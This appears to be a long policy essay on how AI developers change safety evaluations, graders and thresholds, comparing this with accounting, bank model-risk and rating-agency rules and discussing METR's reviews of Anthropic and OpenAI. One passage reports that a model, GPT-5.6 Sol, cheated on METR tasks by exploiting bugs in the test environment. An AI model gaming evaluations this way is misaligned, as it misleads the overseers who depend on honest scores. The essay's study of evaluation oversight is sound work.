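The two tests have different scoring rules, so Astra's fall from 100% to 39% is not necessarily due to leaked answers. The original combines five attempts at each flaw and gives credit for partial progress, such as crashing the program. The newer version counts only attempts that end with the model running code of its choice. Its published scores are all multiples of 0.5%, which would fit an average over ten attempts at each of the 20 flaws.

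That difference could be large. If Astra succeeded in 39% of its attempts at every flaw, it would succeed at least once in five attempts about 92% of the time (1 − 0.61⁵). The true figure would be lower, because some flaws are harder than others and OpenAI believes that some may not allow full success. Still, the scoring rule might explain much of the fall, in which case leaked answers would explain less of it. OpenAI could find out by applying both rules to both sets of flaws, which should take little extra testing if it has recorded each attempt.

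The newer test did answer the most important question, because Astra could not have memorized attacks on flaws disclosed after its training data ended. Astra also far outscored its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on this test, even compared with the 11.5% Sol reached with fewer limits. The size of the lead is less certain, because the launch announcement gives Astra 39.0% on the newer flaws, while an appendix that OpenAI added to the system card on September 22 gives 31.5%. The card's change log does not mention a revision.

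OpenAI had also changed the original test's scoring rule since the previous system card, for GPT-5.6. Under the rule described in that card, a model's score depended on how many of 16 abilities it had demonstrated for each flaw. In Astra's card, a model that achieves full code execution automatically gets credit for all 16. A model that achieved full code execution but demonstrated only 12 of the abilities would go from 75% to 100% on that flaw. OpenAI disclosed the new rule, along with an update to its internal test systems, and wrote that scores had increased slightly overall, but did not say by how much.

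OpenAI handled its biology tests better. Before retiring two tests for Critical biological ability, it ran Astra on them and on their three replacements. Astra scored 0% on one old test, where the threshold was 30%, and 11% on the other, where the threshold was 90%. It also fell short on all three replacements. On predicting the function of a protein, for instance, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. Readers can therefore see that the switch did not change the outcome for this model.

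### Restating earlier results

After a change of method, old scores remain in old reports, and readers will compare them with new ones. Company accounts have the same problem. If a company changes how it values its stock of goods, this year's profit is no longer comparable with last year's. IAS 8, an international accounting standard, deals with this by distinguishing three kinds of change:

| Kind of change | What the company does about earlier years | Equivalent in an AI test |
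|---|---|---|
| Accounting policy: a different way of measuring the same thing | Restates them as if the new policy had always applied | A new scoring rule or set of tasks |
| Accounting estimate: new information about something uncertain | Leaves them alone and uses the new figure from now on | A new survey of how long experts need for a task |
| Error: a mistake or omission in earlier accounts | Restates them and discloses the size of the correction | A faulty grader or a misconfigured run |

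A company buys a machine for €100,000 and expects it to last ten years, so it charges €10,000 a year against profit. After four years, €60,000 of the cost remains, and engineers find that the machine will last only three more years. Because this is a new estimate, the company charges €20,000 a year from then on and leaves the earlier accounts as they were. If the company had instead recorded the wrong purchase price, it would have to correct the earlier years too.

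METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve that shows how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Until March 3, 2026, the calculation contained an extra term that made every curve slightly too flat. METR (2026) called this a mistake and removed the term, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. It published a comparison of the original and corrected results for all models.

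METR then tried other reasonable ways to fit the curve. For Claude Opus 4.6, the highest-scoring model at the time, the resulting horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5. Excluding publicly available tasks cut its horizon from almost 12 hours to just over 7. Neither the standard curve nor the inclusion of public tasks is a mistake, so adopting one of the alternatives would be a change of policy rather than a correction. A developer that wanted a lower score would be tempted to call it a correction anyway, because corrections sound compulsory and changes of policy need a reason.

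OpenAI corrected Astra's system card on September 22, after finding that it had misconfigured a set of tests on health questions. The change log includes the date and the reason but not the size of the correction. The score for one of those tests, HealthBench Professional, is 63.4% in the launch announcement and 64.7% in the corrected card. On the same day, OpenAI published Astra's scores on updated versions of several alignment tests and kept the earlier results in the main text, so readers can compare the two sets.

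When it is hard to tell whether a change to a safety test is a new policy or a new estimate, the AI developer should restate its earlier results. This departs from the accounting standard IAS 8, which treats doubtful changes as estimates, so the company doesn't have to restate anything. Applied to safety tests, that default would give developers a reason to describe their changes vaguely. Restating is also usually much easier for a developer, which can apply the new rule to stored answers, than for a company that has to reconstruct years of accounts.

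The standard bars a company that restates an old year from using knowledge it could only have gained later, and that rule is worth keeping. An old model may score much higher with this year's tools, but that does not show that the developer was careless in testing it with the tools it had. The restated score should appear beside the original, not replace it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page updated with new measurements, does this by offering both the current version and the one from March 2025.

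### When no comparison is possible

Under IAS 8, a company may leave earlier years unrestated only if it cannot restate them after every reasonable effort, and it has to explain why. METR gave reasons for leaving out 19 of its 33 models. Some were no longer publicly available, others, such as GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the software through which they use tools, and others had been far behind the best models of their time. Leaving out models for that last reason is a sensible way to save effort, but it is a choice, so a developer should not list them as impossible to test.

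Developers have less excuse than outside testers for not rerunning old models on a changed test, because they can keep their own models. METR, an outside tester, loses access to a model when the company retires it. It ran an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on its new tasks before losing access, but had to use the old software.

Tests also disappear, as the CORE-Bench task with the missing dataset did. Lee and Brumley tried to prevent this by pinning the exact versions of the operating system, the V8 source code and all the other software their tests depend on, so that anyone can rebuild the same environment years later. A frozen reference version needs the same protection, or it will gradually stop working.

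If no model can run under both the oldest and the newest method, a developer can sometimes compare them through an intermediate version. The developer compares versions 1 and 2 on one set of models and versions 2 and 3 on another, then adds the effects. This increases the uncertainty, since two comparisons with independent margins of 4.5 points each give a total margin of about 6.4 points. Adding the effects also assumes that a change affects both sets of models equally, which the CORE-Bench results make doubtful.

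If only a few tasks are missing, the developer can report the range of possible scores. Suppose that 12 of the 200 tasks depend on a website that has closed, and a new model solves 98 of the other 188. It would have scored 49% on the full test if it had failed all 12 and 55% if it had solved them all. If the threshold is 50%, the developer cannot tell which side of it the model falls on, and dropping the 12 tasks to report 52.1% would hide that.

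Comparing two methods is uninformative if the model solves nearly everything under both, because the scores will agree even if one method is much harder for weaker models. METR (2026) reported in February that even its expanded task set was nearly saturated, so its next revision may face this problem.

In other cases, there is no reliable number. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating unusually often on its tasks, for example by exploiting bugs in the test environment. The time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts, so METR did not consider the result robust and based its judgment on other evidence.

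OpenAI's system card for Astra warns that scores from earlier cards are usually not directly comparable, because policies, graders and datasets change. The warning is accurate, but it covers so many tests that it tells readers very little about any one of them. When a developer cannot compare two versions of a test, it should name the test, explain how it tried to compare them and why that failed, and say whether the change probably raised or lowered scores, if it knows. A chart of the results should have a visible break where the test changed, because a continuous line would make a change in the test look like a change in the models.

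## Who reviews and approves a change

A side-by-side run can show that a new grader lowers a score by 7 points, but not whether the new grader is right. Someone has to examine the disputed answers, decide which method is better and, if necessary, refuse the change. JPMorgan and S&P both had people in that role but still made the changes.

### Effective challenge in banking

The US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, addressed this problem in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. They issued it nine months before JPMorgan switched risk models. Its guiding principle is *effective challenge*, or critical review by people who can find a risk model's weaknesses and get them fixed. Reviewers need the technical skill to object well, enough influence to get their objections acted on, and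 a reason to object. That reason is stronger when they work separately from the developers and when the bank's pay and culture reward criticism. JPMorgan's internal reviewers, who knew about the spreadsheets, seem mainly to have lacked influence.

The supervisors also explained why a bank can't leave this job to the people who use the risk model. Managers complain about results that hurt them, which is often useful, but they are less likely to question results that help them. The same probably holds for a team waiting to release an AI model. It will look much harder for faults in a danger test that the model failed by scoring too high than in one where it scored low.

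Under SR 11-7, validation was mainly the responsibility of people who had not built or used the risk model and had no stake in whether it was found valid. Developers could do some of the testing themselves if an independent person reviewed it critically. Material changes needed validation too. When a bank adjusted a risk model, the supervisors recommended comparing both the old and new versions' forecasts with actual outcomes. If the new version did no better, it needed more work before it replaced the old one.

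An AI developer can run both versions of a test, but usually has no later outcomes to compare the results with. The decision therefore depends more on the reviewer's judgment, so the reviewer's independence matters even more than it does in a bank.

### The looser text of 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps the principle of effective challenge in nearly the same terms. Reviewers should have expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made.

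SR 26-2 drops much of the surrounding detail. It no longer says separately that material changes need validation, and instead lists the "frequency and scope of model changes" among the things that affect how and when a bank validates. It also omits the warning about users who don't question favorable results and the reference to reviewers' pay.

The agencies also wrote that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on how the bank organizes its risk staff. A bank with an urgent business need may use a risk model before validation is complete. It should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, explain them to the people involved, and decide on controls, such as restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

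Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor management of a risk model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, so banks have to rely on their general risk practices for them. AI developers were never subject to either document and can only borrow ideas from them.

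There is a decent case for the looser text. The agencies cited fifteen years of supervisory experience and feedback from banks, and wanted the effort to match the risk. Reviewers who must fully review every minor calculation have less time for the important ones. Separate departments can also be an empty formality, as the S&P case showed.

The case against it is that structure is much easier to check than rigor. An outsider can see from an organization chart whether the reviewer reports to the person who wants the change, but has to repeat part of the review to judge its quality. The exception for urgent use is also worrying, because JPMorgan's managers, who were in breach of a risk limit, could easily have called their new risk model an urgent business need.

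SR 26-2's definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic calculations, "such as those found within spreadsheets". JPMorgan's value-at-risk calculation as a whole was statistical and would still have counted as a model. But the mistake that halved the movements in rates was simple arithmetic in a spreadsheet, and a reviewer who took the exclusion too literally might not have looked there.

I̶n bank supervision, at least, examiners can ask to see the work.

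An AI developer that copied the looser text would have the same freedom, but no one outside the company would be entitled to check how it used that freedom.

### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the officer is in charge of carrying out. The board approves the changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees that helps choose the company's directors. Changing a threshold therefore requires approval from people who do not run the company day to day.

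The same two executives also approve Anthropic's risk reports and make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough for a model to go ahead. The board and the trust receive that decision afterwards. They must approve the report themselves only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already create much of the risk.

The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Anthropic needs the board's approval to rewrite a threshold, but this officer alone can decide to interpret the existing wording differently, which is how S&P's formula changed.

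The board has even less of a role in the tests themselves. In October 2024 it stopped approving individual evaluations in advance because, according to Anthropic, the most accurate ones changed too often. That is a good reason not to make directors vote on prompts and time limits, but it does not justify having no independent approval at all. The policy does not name anyone else who must agree before a team replaces a set of tasks or a scoring rule. A third party checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

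Anthropic's rules on outside review apply to its risk reports, not to edits of the policy. Outside review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for one. It had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, but Anthropic had parts of that report reviewed anyway.

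Under OpenAI's framework, the company's Safety Advisory Group advises on individual models, approves the threat models, decides in unclear cases whether the framework covers a model, and can recommend changes to the framework itself. The group has the expertise and a formal role in the process, but its members are company leaders and they cannot block a change. They may ask independent experts for an opinion, but don't have to.

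OpenAI decides in advance what scores indicate that a model has crossed a threshold, and this limits later changes. But the group can still judge a test's soundness after seeing the result. Suppose the invented model scores 52% against a cutoff of 50%, and the group decides that the grader was too generous and gives the test little weight. This has the same effect as using a stricter grader, but no log shows a change. The group should therefore record the objection as a change of method and check whether it would also have changed decisions about earlier models.

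OpenAI also signed agreements with four independent assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

### METR's review of the automated-research threshold

On November 5, 2026, METR published two documents about Anthropic that are the closest thing so far to an outside review of a threshold decision. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August report and the models Anthropic had on July 15. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much Anthropic's progress had sped up by the autumn.

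METR had unusually good access. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from August 12 to October 29, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers. METR's own list of the material, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also includes forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not request or receive permission to use the unreleased models.

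METR also read the private version of the August report, in which Anthropic was less sure than in the public version that the speedup was below a factor of two. Anthropic's best estimate was just below two. It considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was accurate, but it would have been just as accurate for a speedup of 1.2.

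For the October estimate, METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. After October 2025, scores on this index rose about 1.9 times as fast as before. The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how hard the tasks are, most of which fit the data about equally well, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. After adding the interviews and the confidential evidence, most of the team settled on a factor of about two, though neither 1.3 nor 3 would have surprised them. By their own subjective estimate, roughly 80% of the increase was due to AI.

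METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible, since an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger.

METR's finding is based on the new definition of the threshold and does not cover the change of definition itself, which Anthropic had made on July 8 and explained in a different part of the August report from the one METR reviewed. A reviewer of the change would have had to check how the same models fared under the old wording and whether the new conditions were sensible.

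METR's own October figures show how much the definition matters. Say the old pace was 10 units a year and the new one is 20, with AI responsible for 80% of the extra 10. Without AI, the pace would have been 12. To cross the threshold, Anthropic would have to reach at least 2 in both of the last two columns:

| Overall speedup | New pace | Pace without AI | Compared with the old pace | Compared with the pace without AI |
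|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 13 | 10.6 | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 20 | 12 | 2 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 | 30 | 14 | 3 times | 2.1 times |

On METR's central estimate, Anthropic would just pass one comparison and fail the other. This arithmetic is rough and assumes that the old pace was the fastest sustained one before AI began to help much, but the split result may partly explain a disagreement. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, summarized the first condition as a comparison with the fastest earlier pace only.

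Readers cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. METR was allowed to say where redactions affected its findings. According to Brinsa, it warned that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

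The terms of METR's work for Anthropic have varied a good deal within a few months. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could edit, but METR signed off on the final text. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review.

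| METR's work | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 summary, September 1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, ten working days with the model | Edit it |
| Misalignment review, October 20 | The internal risk report only | Veto or redact it; Anthropic did neither |
| Automated-research documents, November 5 | The private risk report, internal data and interviews | Redact non-public information; Anthropic removed much of the key evidence from the October assessment |

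An earlier, less noticed review is better evidence that outsiders find real faults. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument rested partly on a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR judged the evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since.

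Anyone reviewing a change of method needs to judge the new test separately from the model. A model can be safe even if the new test it passed is bad, and approving the test because the model seems safe would leave a bad test in place for the next model.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs the old and new methods and the raw answers from both. In the earlier example, a new grader lowered the invented model's score from 52% to 45%. Those two percentages alone give a reviewer almost nothing to object to, but with the raw answers, the reviewer can start with the 22 on which the graders disagree.

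Suppose an expert reads those 22 answers and finds that 11 of the 18 newly rejected ones and all four newly accepted ones were correct. Adding the 86 answers that both graders accepted gives 101, or 50.5%. The model is still over the 50% line, but the new grader would have put it well under. The expert should also read a sample of the answers on which the graders agree, because both could be making the same mistake.

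The right to publish matters even if the developer never interferes. Suppose ten reviewers produce seven favorable reports and three critical ones. If the developer can veto the three, the public may see only the favorable ones. Letting the developer redact reports does less damage, provided the reviewer can say what kind of evidence is missing and whether the conclusion depends on it. A review of a change in method should usually contain less that needs to be hidden. The developer can keep the test questions secret and still let the reviewer publish how many answers changed, in which direction, and whether the model crossed a threshold.

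A reviewer's pay must not depend on its conclusions. Rating agencies were paid by issuers who could take their next deal to another agency, and an AI developer that chooses and pays its reviewer has the same leverage. Under Anthropic's policy, a reviewing organization may not have a financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve the choice. METR did its September assessment unpaid, but an unpaid evaluator still depends on the developer for the access it needs to do its work. Appointing reviewers for a fixed term would help with both pay and access, if the developer had to give a public reason for ending the term early.

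The hardest condition to meet is the power to block a change, which gives a reviewer the influence to challenge it effectively. None of the outside reviewers described here has this power. It could be limited to refusing material changes to a test, which would address the objection that a company should not hand control of its releases to a nonprofit that answers to nobody in particular. If the reviewer refused a change, the developer would keep using the old version to make decisions, but could still run the new test and publish the result. If the board thought the reviewer was wrong, it could overrule the refusal in writing and give its reasons.

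### Too few reviewers, and too close

Few people can do this work, and many of them know each other. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR.

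The last point seems the strongest. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisor. The point about social ties is harder to judge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who own shares in the company, and its policy also excludes reviewers with relatives, partners or housemates there. Neither rule covers friends, or people who hope to work at the company one day. On the other side, a thoroughly captured reviewer would probably have avoided publishing a finding like METR's, which was that Anthropic may have crossed a threshold it had judged uncrossed. METR published it three days after the company warned investors about that threshold.

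The small number of outside reviewers is also a limit. Six METR employees have access to Anthropic's internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and METR is also one of OpenAI's four assessors. Working for both companies makes METR less dependent on either and lets it notice when one adopts a weaker test than the other. But a type of problem that METR tends to miss could go unnoticed at both.

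Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that auditors have little to audit, because companies do not make standardized claims about the risk of losing control of AI and there are no settled methods for measuring it. Adding staff would not supply those claims or methods.

Reviewing a change is a smaller job than judging a company's overall risk, though, so the shortage should be less severe. METR's work on Anthropic's acceleration took eleven weeks. Checking a new grader means reading some disputed answers and repeating some statistics, which might take two people two weeks. Ten material changes of that size in a year would take a developer 40 person-weeks, or about one full-time reviewer. Statisticians, exam designers and people who validate risk models at banks could do much of this work without being experts on AI catastrophes.

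Changes to thresholds need a different kind of review. People who know how weapons programs fail should judge whether a danger threshold for biology belongs at 80% or 70%, and even METR's own staff disagreed on whether AI progress had "doubled". For these changes, a developer would do better to ask two reviewers who work separately and publish both answers, especially if they differ.

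## When a change takes effect and which AI models it covers

After a reviewer approves a new method, the developer still has to decide which models it applies to and from what date. The hypothetical model from earlier scored 52% on the old version of its test and 48.9% on the new one, where the threshold is 50% for both. Before the new score was calculated, staff had looked for faulty tasks mainly among those the model had solved. Suppose the reviewer missed this uneven search.

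The developer could use the new method only for later models, or re-test every model and use the new scores. It could also run both methods for a fixed period, such as six months, and use the stricter result, which on a danger test is the higher score. The table shows how each rule applies to this change and to the reverse, a tightening that raises a model's score from 48.9% to 52%.

| Rule | Loosening: 52% old, 48.9% new | Tightening: 48.9% old, 52% new |
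|---|---|---|
| New method for later models only | 52% counts: stronger safeguards | 48.9% counts: no stronger safeguards |
| Re-test all models, use the new scores | 48.9% counts: no stronger safeguards | 52% counts: stronger safeguards |
| Stricter result for six months | 52% counts: stronger safeguards for six months, then none | 52% counts: stronger safeguards from the first day |

Under the first rule, nobody can spare a model the safeguards by changing its test. But the next model with the same ability would score 48.9% and go without the safeguards, so the developer could replace the old model with the new one. If a change makes the test stricter, the rule leaves in use a model that the developer's own best test places above the threshold, much as Moody's left its old ratings in place after correcting its code. The rule also needs to define "later", or a developer could stop testing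 a nearly finished model, adopt the new method and start again.

Re-testing every model after a change treats equivalent models the same way, but it also lets a developer benefit immediately from loosening a test or threshold. In this case, the safeguards are removed the day the change takes effect.

The third rule allows time to find mistakes. When a colleague checked the tasks the model had failed, 12 more turned out to be faulty, and the score went back up to 52.3%. If the correction comes within the six months, the safeguards stay in place. If 48.9% was right, the developer has kept unnecessary safeguards for six months.

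Re-testing need not include every old model. A model that scored 20% is unlikely to cross a 50% threshold because of a new grader. Leaving models out requires more caution when the test setup changes, as the CORE-Bench results showed. If a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall them, so the only use of a re-test is to warn people.

### What rating agencies must do

Rating agencies face the same choice with their existing ratings, and both US and EU rules rule out the first option. SEC Rule 17g-8, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Policies, procedures, and internal controls* (2020), requires agencies to have procedures for applying a material change consistently to all current and future ratings that the change covers. If the change concerns how an agency monitors existing ratings, the agency must apply it to them within a "reasonable period". The length of that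 period depends on the number of ratings, the complexity of the method and the type of borrower or security.

The EU's regulation on credit rating agencies sets deadlines. According to the online rulebook of ESMA, the EU authority that supervises the agencies, an agency must publish a proposed material change and take comments for one month. When it makes the change, it must immediately disclose which ratings are likely to be affected and put them under observation. It must then review those ratings within six months and re-rate any that the combined effect of the changes alters. CI Ratings (2026), one of the agencies, repeats the one-month consultation rule almost word for word in its own procedures.

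An agency that discovers an error must immediately notify ESMA and the affected borrowers, correct the error and begin the same six-month review, without first taking comments for a month. If this regulation had existed in 2007, Moody's would have had to put the affected notes under observation as soon as it corrected its code and finish reviewing them within six months, whereas it actually took eleven months to begin downgrading them.

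A related rule, *Assessing that a credit rating methodology is continuous*, requires rating agencies to keep using a method unless they have an "objective reason" to change it. It also requires methods that can promptly incorporate the findings of a review, so agencies can't use continuity to justify ignoring a known fault.

AI developers could adopt the observation period. A model near the threshold would carry a public note that its result was under review while a re-test was pending. Six months seems too long for the re-test, though, because a developer has far fewer models than an agency has ratings, and much of the testing is automatic.

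### Fixing the method before the result

The date of a change also shows whether the developer already knew the result. Suppose staff could defend five versions of a test equally well, and a model's scores on such versions average 52%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A developer that picks a version before running it has about a 16% chance of a convenient score, meaning one below 50%. If it runs all five before picking, the chance of at least one such score rises to 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%, assuming that the versions vary independently. A reviewer who looked only at the chosen version would find nothing wrong with it.

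Choosing a change early does not help if the developer can predict its effect on scores. Anyone who has tested a few models knows that a shorter time limit will probably lower scores. So an early change still needs a side-by-side run and a review.

Medicine has the most experience with this problem. A drug trial may measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and a dozen other outcomes, so researchers who chose the main outcome afterwards could often find one that had improved. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register each trial and its main outcome publicly by the time the first patient enrolls.

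Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, checked 323 published trials in three fields of medicine. Only 147 had registered a clear main outcome before the trial ended. In 46 of those (31%), the published outcomes did not match the registered ones. They could assess the effect of the discrepancy in 23 cases, and in 19 it favored a statistically significant result.

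Registration did not stop researchers from switching outcomes, and more than half of the trials had no adequate register entry to check against. But without the register, nobody could have counted the switches or noticed that most were in the same direction.

AI developers do a little of this in private. OpenAI sets its cutoff scores before it tests a model, but its framework commits it to publishing information about testing for major releases, not to filing a plan beforehand. Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance in 2024, partly because predefined tests "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative". That is a good reason not to rely on planned tests alone, but registration allows unplanned ones too. Researchers can report an unplanned outcome if they label it as unplanned, and developers could do the same with an extra test.

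A registered plan for an AI test would specify the tasks, elicitation, grader and threshold, as well as how to count refusals and when to drop a faulty task. The developer could keep the questions secret and publish a *hash*, a short string computed from the test files. Editing even one character in the files would change the hash, so an auditor with access to them could later recompute it and confirm that the questions were the same.

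Registration would also make it easier to trust changes made after an awkward result. A developer that replaces a test after seeing the result, as OpenAI did with ExploitBench, can register the new tasks, scoring rule and threshold before it runs the model on them. Readers would then know that the developer had not chosen the new test for the score it gave.

### Tightening at once, loosening later

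If the stricter of the old and new results counts for a while, a tightening takes effect immediately and a loosening has to wait. The EU's deadlines for rating agencies treat both kinds of change the same, which makes sense because a rating that is too low hurts the borrower and one that is too high hurts investors. In a test of dangerous abilities, underestimating the danger can do more harm than overestimating it. A developer that keeps strong safeguards on a harmless model for six months loses some money and annoys some customers, but can then remove them. If it removes them from a dangerous model, restoring them later may be too late to prevent harm.

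A delay also removes much of the benefit of a self-serving change. In 2026, Anthropic has published a system card for a new model roughly every seven weeks. At that pace, if loosening a test or threshold took six months to take effect, a change made to help one model would come too late for that model and probably for the next three.

The objection is that the developer would make all those decisions using a test it knows is bad. If leaked answers had inflated the scores, several models in a row might carry safeguards they did not need. A threshold that is too easy to cross can also make a company less honest about crossing it. GovAI reports this as one justification for Anthropic's 2026 rewrite: reaching a higher threshold could have forced very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had done so.

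The rule could even discourage tightening. A team that can adopt a stricter test in a day but needs six months to drop it may decide not to try it at all. A developer can avoid this by giving an experimental test an end date. It has to set the date before it sees any results, because adding one after a bad result is itself a loosening.

Most of the objection about bad tests is resolved if the delay expires and confirmed errors are exempt from it. After six months, the new method takes effect unless the reviewer has found a fault in it. Errors that an outsider confirms can be corrected sooner. Suppose the old grader counted blank answers as correct, and six of the model's 104 solutions were blank. An outsider could probably confirm that in an afternoon, and the score should drop to 98 of 200, or 49%, the same day.

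Before removed tasks qualify for the exception, though, the outsider should check the tasks that the model failed as well as the errors that the developer points out. In the invented case, that check would have kept the safeguards in place. EU law lets a rating agency correct an error without outside confirmation, but the agency has to tell its supervisor immediately. The exception needs an outsider because a developer's voluntary test has no such supervisor.

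Some changes raise one model's score and lower another's, so they are neither a loosening nor a tightening overall. The rule still works because the developer can apply it to each model separately.

### Urgent changes

Developers should be able to tighten controls in an emergency without seeking approval. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company restored a limited way to execute code fairly quickly, then checked the remaining work case by case. Some of it resumed under the new controls, and some needed further changes first.

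OpenAI's new monitoring system uses a much shorter deadline. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

Loosening a test or threshold urgently is harder to justify, but it can be legitimate. Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw in a released model, and the developer has a repaired version ready. A broken grader puts the repaired version over a threshold, so the rules block its release and the flawed model stays in use. The developer could reasonably use a corrected grader for that one release, for a fixed number of days, if someone outside the team that wants the release signs the approval.

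There should also be a default in case the later review never happens. For example, if a rating agency discovers that a conflict of interest influenced a rating and does not revise or reaffirm it within 15 calendar days, the SEC's rule requires the agency to put the rating on watch or review and publish the reason. For an AI test, the old method could automatically return on day 16 unless an independent reviewer had approved the new one. If the reviewer rejected the change, the developer would have to reopen any decision that depended on it.

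The developer should also count its emergency changes. Several in one year would suggest that the normal procedure is too slow or that staff have learned to avoid it.

### Requirements that move with competitors

A developer's requirements can also loosen without an edit if its policy ties them to what other companies do. OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025 and summarized it in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

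The clause applies only if another company develops or releases a model with High or Critical ability without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. OpenAI may then lower its own safeguards in that area only if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, remain more protective than the other company and share information to support that claim.

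The best argument for the clause is that safeguards achieve less when an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere. An attacker refused by OpenAI can go to the rival, while a biologist with a legitimate question loses a useful tool. The clause also leaves the thresholds unchanged. OpenAI would still have to rate its model High or Critical, so the public could see that the company had changed the safeguards a rating requires, not how it rates models.

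But if several companies had such a clause, the least careful one could set the standard for all of them. For example, if three companies' safeguards stopped 95%, 90% and 60% of harmful requests, the first two could drop to 65% and 62% and still be more protective than the third. Each could argue that it was adding little risk, since a model with weaker safeguards was already available. The third company would no longer look careless by comparison, and if it later improved its safeguards, attackers could still turn to the other two models.

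OpenAI's wording implies that it would have to raise its safeguards again if the rival did, but gives no deadline. An expiry date would help here too. The lower safeguard level could lapse after six months unless OpenAI confirmed that the rival's model was still available and poorly protected.

Another passage in the framework could have a similar effect without requiring OpenAI to announce that a rival's behavior has lowered the standard. Under that passage, the Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient.

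Anthropic's policy has moved in this direction with each major version. According to GovAI, the 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protections. Since February 2026, Anthropic has started from a lower level of safeguards and promised to go further in certain situations.

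Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment if necessary in two of those situations. In the first, it has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The second promise does not apply if even one of those competitors can't make that case. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but doesn't commit to it.

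The two companies' clauses also have different effects when information is missing, which will happen often because companies know little about each other's safeguards. OpenAI needs proof that a rival is careless before it can loosen its safeguards, so they stay in place without that proof. Anthropic's second promise binds it only if it has evidence that all its rivals are careful, so it is free to proceed when it doesn't know. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies.

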